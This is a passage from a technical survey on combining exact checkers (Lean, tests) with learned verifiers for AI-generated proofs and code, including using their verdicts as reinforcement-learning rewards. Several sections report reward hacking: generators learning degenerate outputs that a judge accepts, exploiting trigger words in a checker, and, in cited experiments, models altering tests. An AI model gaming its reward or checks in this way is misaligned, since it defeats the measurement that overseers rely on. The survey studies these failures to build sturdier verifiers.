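Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect unnoticed bugs or code that had become harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may have different results. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For a cascade, a published threshold would work better than leaving tired reviewers to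 decide which cases to skim.

Two other studies describe the same pressure from the reviewers' side. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. It found that these loads can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, and that some developers used AI reviews to decide where to direct their attention. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests to review and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. Both studies rely on people's own accounts, so they help explain the company's figures but do not measure how many errors reviewers missed.

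### Errors by reviewers

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and these matter most when valid solutions are rare. The human graders in *The Open Proof Corpus* were correct about 90% of the time. Suppose a reviewer with that accuracy on both good and bad solutions graded the 200 Erdős solutions, 13 of which were meaningful answers. The reviewer would approve about 12 of the 13 but also about 19 of the other 187, so more than 60% of the approved solutions would be wrong.

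A second review of only the approved solutions would help a lot. It would add about 30 reviews to the original 200 and leave about 10 or 11 good solutions and 2 bad ones. This assumes the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because both may misread an ambiguous problem the same way. Giving the second reviewer a different task, such as comparing the result with the original question, may make shared mistakes less likely.

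Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review. This suggests giving human reviewers a list of suspected errors along with the proof, although one success does not show how often the tool would find such errors.

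Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. Five mathematicians graded the agent's first solution to Erdős problem 1051, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" without stating them. Four accepted this step and the fifth considered it too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from another run. In such a case, a cascade could have the generator write out the disputed step, then send the new version back to the same reviewers.

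## Using the combined verdict as a training reward

Reinforcement learning uses the verdicts to train the generator, which the cascades described so far do not do. The generator writes several answers to a problem, the verifier gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If the verifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training makes that kind more common too.

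An error rate measured before training therefore becomes inaccurate as the generator changes. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong answer that has a certain feature and rejects all other wrong answers. If 1% of the generator's wrong answers have the feature, the false acceptance rate is 1%. If training raises that share to 50%, the false acceptance rate becomes 50%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Thresholds set on a labelled sample, such as those of Jung and colleagues, don't prevent it, because the new outputs no longer resemble the sample.

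### Rewards relative to a group

Most of the systems in this section use *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The correct answer in the opening example is 5. Suppose the generator writes four solutions that give 5, 45, 7 and 50, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. The table shows the advantages.

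| Verdicts | 5 (correct) | 45 | 7 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four are right | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| The verifier wrongly accepts 45 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The verifier wrongly rejects 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false acceptance makes a wrong answer more likely and reinforces the correct one less. The false rejection leaves four equal rewards, so the generator learns nothing from that group. A false rejection can also make a correct answer less likely. If two of the four answers were correct and the verifier rejected one of them, that correct answer would get −0.58.

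Groups with equal rewards are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong in 66% of cases. Most of the computing time spent on such a problem is wasted.

### Rules first, then a model judge

Training on mathematics usually relies on rule-based answer matchers. Xin's audit showed that these matchers reject many correct answers because of their format. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which a model judge rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. The judge also compares each answer with a reference answer, so this method needs problems with known solutions.

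The team measured *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. On solutions by a strong reasoning model, three common rule-based matchers had a precision of about 99% or higher. Their recall on mathematics problems ranged from 78% to 95%, depending on the matcher and the problem set. On general science questions, it fell to between 35% and 58%. Recall was lower for stronger generators, probably because they solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

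The next table gives each verifier's precision and recall on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, followed by the accuracy of the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, after training with that verifier. Skywork-OR1 is a harder set of mathematics problems. The mathematics results are averages over six benchmarks, and the science results are for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each figure is from the best point in the run.

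| Verifier | Precision; recall | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 99.5%; 93.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then a general 1.5B model | 98.6%; 96.8% | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier, a published 1.5B judge | 99.4%; 98.7% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then the team's own fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 98.3%; 97.3% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

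Adding the general model raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and training time by 25.7%. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a similar system, TinyV, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased time per step by 6%. The gain was larger on science questions, where the rules rejected more correct answers. This fits the idea that false rejections had been hindering training.

The high precision in the table mostly reflects the rules, because most accepted answers pass them and never reach the judge. When the general model judged the DeepScaleR answers that the rules did not accept, only 70% of those it accepted were correct. These errors have little effect on the total while the judge decides few cases, but during training the generator can learn to produce many more answers that fail the rules and pass the judge.

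### A rising reward and falling accuracy

This happened with Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned judge. At regular points in the run, they had GPT-4o check answers to 1,000 training questions and used its verdicts only as a reference, not for training. In a separate test, GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with those of two human annotators. For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward stayed close to the reference reward. Then the training reward rose sharply while the reference reward fell, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The generator had learned to write degenerate outputs that the judge accepted even though they did not answer the question. The two rewards also separated after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions.

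Accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not reveal this. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rules did not accept. But it had also made the judge more likely to accept one type of degenerate output, with the acceptance rate rising from 21.7% to 35.0%.

The general model that the team started from also accepted many such outputs in a separate test, but the generator did not exploit this during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generator was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a judge that was not exploited in one run may still be exploited by a stronger generator. A bigger judge only partly solves the problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the degenerate outputs on average, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

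The type of judge mattered more. xVerify-3B gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and it accepted at most about 1% of each main type of degenerate output. During training with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o reference. The generator solved 21.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in the final steps, compared with a best result of 15.3% with rules alone. This is only one run, but it is a good reason to prefer judges that give only a verdict when that verdict is used as a reward.

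### Grading within the rule-based verdict

HERO, a training method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, gives the learned verifier less influence over the reward. The rules divide the answers to a problem into accepted and rejected ones, and a reward model then scores the answers only within each group. Rejected answers get a reward between −α and α, and accepted answers get one between 1 − β and 1 + β. In each group, the lowest-scoring answer gets the reward at the bottom of the range, and the highest-scoring answer gets one near the top.

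The table applies this to the four answers, with α and β set to 0.05, the value the team used for problems that rules can check easily. The reward-model scores are invented, and the highest goes to the wrong answer, 45.

| Answer | Reward-model score | Advantage, reward model alone | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 6 | +0.45 | 0.95 | +1.73 |
| 45 | 8 | +1.34 | 0.05 | −0.44 |
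| 7 | 2 | −1.34 | −0.05 | −0.68 |
| 50 | 4 | −0.45 | −0.02 | −0.60 |

Training with the reward model alone would push the generator towards 45. HERO limits the damage from a bad score by keeping the reward for 45 well below that for the answer the rules accepted, however high the reward model scores 45. But this also means that the reward model cannot fully correct a false rejection, whereas the judge in Huang and colleagues' system can.

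The protection disappears when the rules reject all four answers. The rewards then differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also small. If the first answer had also been wrong and the scores had stayed the same, the advantages would be +0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, the same as with the reward model alone. HERO can therefore learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal, but in standard GRPO the reward model alone determines the advantages in those groups, which may be the majority on hard problems.

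Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems that a rule-based matcher could check and on another 2,000 where the matcher had failed to confirm a model's answer. Each table cell gives average accuracy first on four benchmarks that are easy to check by rules, then on two that are hard to check, where GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
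|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4%; 54.6% | 58.3%; 57.1% | 62.0%; 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1%; 53.7% | 47.4%; 54.2% | 56.8%; 56.5% |

HERO did best in both settings, but its lead was much smaller after training on problems that were hard to check. Training on these problems with rules alone gave a score of 47.4% on the first set of benchmarks, slightly below the 48.2% the generator scored before reinforcement learning. Some of these problems may have been difficult to solve rather than hard to check, since the matcher also rejects wrong answers.

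The restriction to groups appears important. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks, a weighted average of the rule-based verdict and the reward model's score reached between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as the 61.0% with rules alone. HERO reached 73.2%, and a reward model ten times as large did not improve that result.

Training with the reward model alone was unstable on problems that were hard to check. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The table's results for the reward model alone therefore probably come from earlier in the run. On problems that rules could check, accuracy stayed at about 80% with the reward model alone.

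### Lean and a learned evaluator at the same time

Exact checking is fast in both of these systems because they check by matching answers. Lean is slower, so the hybrid system of Milikic and colleagues predicts any verdicts that Lean has not returned when the learned evaluator finishes.

In each training step, the prover writes eight proofs for each of 128 theorems. Fixed rules give no reward for proofs without usable code or with forbidden commands such as `sorry`. While 64 Lean workers check the proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds each, the eight graphics processors that run the prover switch to running the evaluator. The evaluator's first model scores each proof, and the evaluator rejects those below 0.5. A second model copies each remaining proof and inserts the messages it predicts Lean would produce. If this model reaches the end of the proof without predicting an error, the evaluator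 accepts the proof.

This scoring takes about 90 seconds, compared with 420 for Lean alone. Writing the proofs and updating the prover takes another 630 seconds either way, so the hybrid system shortens a training step by 31%, from 1,050 to 720 seconds.

The evaluator's verdicts were 87.8% accurate on the benchmark described earlier, which consists of Lean proofs from other provers. The rewards are more accurate because many come directly from Lean. In a replay of recorded proofs from the team's own prover, 92.5% of the combined verdicts matched Lean's.

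The team trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with several kinds of reward and tested it on miniF2F's 488 problems, using Lean to check the final proofs. In the table, pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
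| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean and the evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean and the evaluator, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% | – |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| The evaluator alone | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |

The hybrid system did about as well as Lean with a 60-second limit. The 0.2-point difference in pass@1 is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same prover, and the hybrid system's lead in pass@32 is also small and may be chance. Lean with a 13-second limit is a more useful comparison because it takes the same time per step as the hybrid system. The hybrid system led it by 2.4 points in pass@1 and 2.7 in pass@32, so the predictions added something beyond what faster Lean checks alone provided. The evaluator alone did worse than the hybrid system, so the Lean verdicts also contributed.

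One reason may be that a time limit makes slow proofs look like failures. In a sample of 24,576 proofs, 870 ran out of time at 60 seconds. Milikic and colleagues rechecked these with a 600-second limit and got a verdict on 797, of which 463 (58.1%) were valid. A reward that treats a timeout as a rejection is therefore wrong more often than right on these proofs, and it also trains the prover to avoid proofs that take Lean a long time to check. The evaluator accepted 80.1% of the 463 valid proofs, but the team does not report how many of the 334 invalid ones the evaluator accepted.

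One pass through about 21,800 training problems took about 400 hours of graphics processor time with Lean alone and 270 with hybrid rewards. Training the evaluator's models took about 730 hours, so the savings would make up for that time only after five or six such runs. The models are public, so other teams can skip this training if they use the same version of Lean. A laboratory with many more processors for Lean may gain less, though adding workers beyond 64 barely helped in the team's test.

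### What happened to the evaluator during training

All the miniF2F results come from a single epoch, or about 170 steps. To see how the evaluators changed with more training, Milikic and colleagues continued three hybrid runs to step 250 and afterwards used Lean to check all the proofs from selected steps. One run used the full evaluator, another used only its first model with a stricter cut-off, and the third used ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier.

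| Evaluator | Accuracy on the benchmark | False acceptance, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Pass@1 after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 87.8% | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| First model alone | 83.1% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

A small difference in accuracy before training can become a large one during training. The first model alone scored less than five points below the full evaluator in accuracy on the benchmark, but by step 250 it accepted almost three quarters of all invalid proofs. With ModernBERT, the prover ended up worse than before training, even though Lean still supplied at least 28% of the rewards.

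The rise for the full evaluator may have a cause other than reward hacking. As a prover improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes, leaving invalid proofs that are harder to recognize. Whatever the cause, more invalid proofs earn a reward. If the proofs without a Lean verdict were typical of the whole batch, the hybrid system would have rewarded about 10% of the invalid proofs at step 25 and 16% at step 250.

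The team does not report miniF2F results after the first epoch, so nobody knows whether the hybrid system would keep up with Lean in a longer run. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge seemed reliable for about 450 steps before it failed. The rate for the full evaluator was rising more slowly by step 250, which is encouraging, but it was still rising.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an operator knows how often the verifier makes mistakes, training can partly correct for them. Let f be the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The first, called the backward correction, replaces the verifier's reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

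(R − f) / (1 − f − r).

Suppose f is 10% and r is 20%. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer gets 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the other 20%, which averages 1. A wrong answer averages 0. The correction gives the right reward on average, although any single reward may be wrong.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 as for 1 and 0. The corrected rewards therefore have to skip this normalization. The backward correction also becomes unstable when the verifier is poor, because 1 − f − r is close to zero and the rewards become very large.

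The second, called the forward correction, needs only the false rejection rate, r. It gives accepted answers a weight of r and rejected answers a weight of r − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely on average, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

Cai and colleagues estimate r, the share of correct answers that the rules reject, during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a small model judge. This is a random audit of the rules by a learned verifier. Suppose the rules accept 600 answers and reject 400, and the judge checks 40 of the rejected ones and finds 6 correct. At that rate, about 60 of the 400 rejected answers are correct, which brings the total number of correct answers to 660 and puts r at about 9%. The estimate depends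 on the judge's accuracy and assumes that every answer the rules accept is correct.

Both corrections assume that mistakes are random given whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a test where rejections depended on the answer's format, so it can work when that assumption is somewhat wrong. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' gains over rule-based rewards were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In a study by Zhu and Kang, the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the generator's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The survey found no test of either correction against a flaw that the generator could learn to exploit. In that case, a fixed estimate of f would soon be out of date.

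### False acceptances and false rejections

If the verifier's mistakes are random, they scale the useful part of the training signal by J = 1 − f − r once the group average is subtracted. A verifier with f at 10% and r at 20% has the same J, 0.7, as one with the rates reversed, so the two should be equally good in this simple model. At J = 0, the verifier gives no information, and below zero, the training signal pushes the generator in the wrong direction.

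In experiments, false rejections lowered scores slightly less than false acceptances did. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes work by Rad and colleagues, who trained models to write code using rewards with random errors. At J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The four-answer example suggests one reason: a false rejection may leave the generator unchanged on a hard problem, while a false acceptance always rewards a wrong answer.

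Some models can tolerate many random errors. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of how much error a particular model can tolerate.

An error's effect on training depends far more on whether the generator can learn to cause it than on whether it is a false acceptance or a false rejection. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A different trigger held accuracy at 64.3%, and the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A false acceptance that the generator can learn to cause may be too rare to notice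 before training and still ruin the run.

Ordinary gaps in test suites seem less dangerous. In one experiment with code, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other tests by only 0.2. The share of false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests the model had found no general way to exploit the gaps. The risk is greater when a model can change the tests, as some models learned to do in other experiments. An operator should therefore run the tests in an environment the generated program cannot alter.

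False rejections also do harm. In one study, correcting a rule-based matcher's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. If a checker rejects every answer in an area of mathematics, the generator cannot learn from rewards in that area. This is a reason to use a strict accept threshold when training with a cascade, but only after checking that enough correct answers to hard problems still pass.

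### Exact checks during the run

Using exact rewards at some training steps can limit the damage, but those steps may have to be frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a fully reliable checker at every tenth step turned a permanent halt in progress into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a reliable checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Milikic and colleagues' hybrid system uses Lean for about 43% of the proofs at every step, which is close to the rate that prevented a collapse. However, those are always the proofs that Lean finishes checking first, so a prover could still learn to write invalid proofs that are slow to check and that the evaluator accepts.

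Exact checks that finish too late to set the reward can still be used to measure the verifier's errors on the generator's current outputs. Milikic and colleagues cancel unfinished checks after 90 seconds, but completing them would take only about 330 seconds more. Writing proofs and updating the prover occupies the graphics processors for about 630 seconds per step, so the Lean workers could probably finish the checks without lengthening the step. The operator would then know the evaluator's false acceptance rate after every step, including on slow proofs, and could stop the run or retrain the evaluator when the rate rises.

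## What to do when no exact verdict arrives

The example of 1,000 candidates assumed that the exact checker judges every candidate it receives. Real checkers leave some undecided, for several reasons:

- The claim has no formal version. The translator in *JURY-RL* produced a Lean statement that compiled for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, but for only 71.5% of those in ProofNet and 66.7% of those in AIME 2025.
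- Nobody finds a proof, one of the cases in which HERMES returns "failed".
- Time runs out, as it did for many valid Lean proofs in the test by Milikic and colleagues.
- No tests exist, or the tests cannot run. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a task where checking the output required an image model that their test environment could not run.
- No expert is free, and the case joins the reviewers' backlog.

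### Why unresolved cases are not typical

Unresolved cases are those that remain after the cascade escalates the learned verifier's uncertain verdicts and the exact checker settles the easier ones.

With one attempt per statement, the Lean pipeline in *JURY-RL* confirmed about 30% of correct answers. If every correct answer had the same 30% chance on each attempt, 16 attempts would leave only 0.3% unconfirmed, but they left 12%. In a separate test on correct MATH500 answers, going from 16 to 64 attempts lowered the unconfirmed share only from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of the answers left after 16 attempts are therefore ones that this prover can rarely confirm.

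The checker can also change the proportion of correct candidates among the cases it leaves unsettled. In the example, the cascade escalated 150 correct candidates and 200 wrong ones, so 43% were correct. Suppose they are mathematical answers, and a Lean pipeline proves 60% of the correct ones but never tries to prove a negation. It settles 90 cases, all of them correct, and only 23% of the remaining 260 are correct. A slow test suite has the opposite effect. One failed test settles a wrong program early, so the programs still running when time is up are more likely to be correct than the average escalated program, unless many of them are stuck in infinite loops.

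An operator can't assume that the unresolved cases resemble the settled ones. The most direct way to find out is to pick unresolved cases at random and examine them much more thoroughly, with longer searches or expert review. Once 140 of these cases have verdicts, the operator can estimate the share of unresolved cases that are correct to within about 8 percentage points.

### Reject, accept or use a second score

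Suppose instead that the exact checker settles 60% of the correct candidates and 60% of the wrong ones. It confirms 90 and refutes 120, which leaves 60 correct and 80 wrong candidates without a verdict. The cascade had already accepted 242 candidates unchecked, 12 of them wrong, so it has now accepted 332.

The cascade can reject or withhold the other 140 candidates, accept them all, or use a second score to decide which to accept. In this example, the second score passes 45 of the 60 correct candidates and 30 of the 80 wrong ones.

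| Policy for the 140 unresolved cases | Accepted in total | Wrong among accepted | Correct candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject or withhold | 332 | 3.6% | 80% |
| Use the second score | 407 | 10.3% | 91% |
| Accept | 472 | 19.5% | 95% |

The best policy depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does compared with the benefit of a correct one. Using the second score adds 45 correct candidates and 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm is less than 1.5 times the benefit. Accepting the rest as well adds 15 correct candidates and 50 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 0.3 times the benefit.

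Withholding suits changes to security-critical software and proofs that someone will publish as verified. The second score suits a system that must answer most questions and whose users can tolerate some mistakes. Accepting everything makes sense for suggestions that a person will check anyway, such as ideas for the next step of a proof.

Rejecting and withholding produce the same acceptances, but the choice matters to anyone who uses the rejections. If the cascade rejects all 140, its false rejection rate rises from 5% to 20% (80 of the 400 correct candidates). If it withholds them, the rate stays at 5%, but coverage falls to 86%. Withholding is better if the verdicts will become training labels or if a mathematician might abandon an approach because of a rejection.

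The second score should use information that the first one lacked. The unresolved cases all had middling scores from the learned verifier, so a single cut-off on those scores probably won't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. Agreement among several sampled answers may work better, and so may a judge with different training if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the verifier. The operator should also measure the second score's accuracy on unresolved cases, since it may be much more accurate on ordinary ones.

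### Recording how the cascade accepted an output

With the second score, the cascade accepts 407 candidates for three different reasons:

| Reason for acceptance | Accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The exact checker confirmed it | 90 | 0 |
| The learned verifier gave it a high score | 242 | 12 (5%) |
| It passed the second score after no exact verdict | 75 | 30 (40%) |

The overall error rate of 10.3% doesn't describe any of these groups. If each output is labeled with its reason, a user who needs reliable results can use only the first group, and the operator can recheck the third when a better prover becomes available.

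Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested a system where such a label would have helped. For each task, a model writes several programs, and the system runs them on the visible tests. It returns the passing program with the highest average token probability under the model. If no program passes, it still returns the one with the highest average.

When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 50 programs per task for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, none passed the visible tests on 38.9% of the tasks. The system solved 33.7% of all tasks. If every returned program that failed a visible test was wrong, about 55% of the others were correct. Labeling the programs that failed would have distinguished them from the rest and shown that they were almost certainly wrong. A failed test is also more serious than a missing verdict because it reveals a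 fault in the program.

### Training when Lean does not confirm an answer

In group-relative training, the generator learns nothing from a group if the system rejects every answer. *JURY-RL* describes a fallback called ResZero ("residual zero"), part of a method for training on problems without reference answers:

1. The generator writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the proposal.
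2. A Lean pipeline like those described earlier tries to prove the proposed answer.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the proposed answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
4. If it does not, ResZero sets the rewards.

ResZero slightly penalizes the majority answer and ranks the other answers by how much support they have among themselves. Let α be the majority's share of the group. For a solution outside the majority, let z be the share of the other minority solutions that give the same answer, and let m be the average of z over the minority. The rewards are:

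- −cα + cα² for each solution in the majority
- α(z − m) + cα² for each solution in the minority

The constant c sets the size of the penalty and was 0.01 in the main experiments. The rewards in a group always add up to zero.

The correct answer to the problem in the opening example is 5. Suppose four solutions give 45, three give 5 and one gives 7, and Lean does not confirm 45. The majority's share is 0.5. Each solution that gives 5 agrees with two of the other three minority solutions, so its z is 2/3. The solution that gives 7 has a z of 0, so the average z of the four minority solutions is 0.5.

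| Answer | Solutions | Reward for each | Advantage for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 5 (correct) | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

Training makes 5 more likely and 7 much less likely, but it hardly changes the unconfirmed majority answer. The result is good here only because 5, the more common minority answer, happens to be correct. If three solutions had given 7 and one had given 5, ResZero would have favoured 7.

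### Results with different fallbacks

The team trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general tasks. The methods in the last four rows use Lean in the same way and differ only in what they do when Lean does not confirm the majority answer.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
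|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Reference answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Lean, then ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Lean, then no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, then reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Lean, then reward the majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

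Models trained with ResZero did about as well as those trained with reference answers, and 0.9 to 2.8 points better than those trained with a majority vote or a model judge. They also produced more varied solutions. When they had several attempts at each mathematics problem, the share of problems they solved at least once was 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than for models trained with reference answers.

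The bottom row casts some doubt on the smaller differences. There, solutions that give the majority answer get the reward whether or not Lean confirms it. By the paper's formulas, this is the same reward as a plain majority vote, yet the results for Qwen2.5-7B differ by 7.3 points. Either the two set-ups differed in some way the paper doesn't describe, or training on majority answers varies a great deal from run to run. ResZero's lead over giving no reward is only 0.7 to 1.9 points. It appears in all three models, which is some evidence that it is real, but repeated training runs would be more convincing.

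### Correct answers without a proof

One objection to ResZero is that it penalizes correct answers that Lean fails to confirm. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of groups without a confirmed answer fell from 47.0% at the start to 29.3% at the last measured checkpoint. *JURY-RL* calls the verdicts in these groups inconclusive, but many of the answers were wrong. The pipeline doesn't try to prove negations, so it can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones that Lean failed to confirm.

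The published rates show that the majority answer was right in 50.9% of groups at the start and 67.9% at the end, and that the pipeline confirmed 88.0% of correct answers. If that last rate stayed constant, roughly 13% of the unconfirmed majority answers were correct at the start and 28% at the end, so the objection becomes more serious as the generator improves.

A small c does not always limit the harm. Suppose seven of the eight solutions give the correct answer, Lean fails to prove it, and the eighth is wrong. The correct solutions each get a reward of only −0.001 and the wrong one gets +0.008, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards turns these into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65. Because c cancels out, the wrong solution gets a strong boost even if c is tiny. The same cancellation occurs whenever the minority solutions all agree or all differ.

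The paper acknowledges that a large penalty may hold back a correct majority answer. The best evidence against this objection is its test of different numbers of proof attempts. With one attempt, the pipeline failed to confirm about 70% of correct answers, but final accuracy was about the same as with 16 attempts. Training on MATH problems therefore seems to tolerate many unproved correct answers. But the test gives little evidence about subjects that Lean's library barely covers, where ResZero would set nearly all the rewards.

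The ResZero fallback rarely promotes a correct minority answer. When the majority was wrong, 78% to 85% of the groups contained no correct solution at all, so the fallback usually favoured one wrong answer over another. Its benefit probably comes from keeping the generator's answers varied. The average number of different answers per problem stayed high with ResZero but soon collapsed under majority voting. Where Lean settles few cases, giving no reward for the unsettled ones is probably safer than using ResZero, because it can't push the generator away from a correct answer.

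Confirmed answers can also be wrong. The Lean pipeline was right on 84.5% of the answers it confirmed, compared with 75.9% for the model judge. The team attributes the pipeline's errors mainly to translation and comparing meaning.

### More attempts

The simplest way to get more verdicts is to let the exact checker try again. On MATH500, raising the number of proof attempts from 16 to 64 doubled the running time, from 324 to 656 seconds, and confirmed 28% of the correct answers that 16 attempts had left unproved. At that rate, the cascade in the example would confirm about 17 of its 60 unresolved correct candidates. It would then accept 84% of the correct candidates instead of 80%, and 3.4% of the 349 candidates it accepted would be wrong.

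Retrying is the only option here that lets you accept more correct outputs without lowering the standard. But the returns diminish quickly, so after a few dozen attempts it is probably better to switch provers or write a new translation.

If every candidate program fails its tests, the generator can also write more candidates. In the study by Galanti and colleagues, writing 50 programs per task instead of 1 lowered the share of LiveCodeBench tasks with no passing program from 77.8% to 38.9%. But 57% of the tasks had no correct program after 500 attempts.

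### Tests written by a model

When a programming task has no tests, a language model can write some from the task description. Many of these tests will be wrong, so counting how many each program passes can be misleading. Suppose a model writes six tests for a program that finds the second-largest distinct number in a list, and two of them wrongly expect 5 for lists such as 5, 5, 3. A faulty program might pass five tests, including both wrong ones, while three correct programs would each pass only the four correct tests.

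A method called CodeT also considers how many programs behave the same way. A simple version groups programs that pass the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. The three correct programs pass four tests, so they score 3 × 4 = 12, while the one faulty program passes five and scores 1 × 5 = 5. The method fails if many programs share a mistake and the tests contain it too, which can easily happen when one model writes both.

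Galanti and colleagues used CodeT to choose among 50 programs from a compressed 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares the results with those from the benchmarks' own visible tests.

| Benchmark | One program, no selection | Model-written tests | Benchmark's visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
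| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

Model-written tests gave 84% of the improvement that the visible tests gave on MBPP+, but only a third on BigCodeBench, where the programs use many software libraries. To find out why, the team wrote 500 programs per task and separated two kinds of selection error. Sometimes a correct program and a wrong one had identical test results, so no selection rule could tell them apart. This lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In other cases the results differed but CodeT chose the wrong program, which lowered accuracy by another 4.3 to 7.7 points. Better tests would therefore usually help more than a better selection rule.

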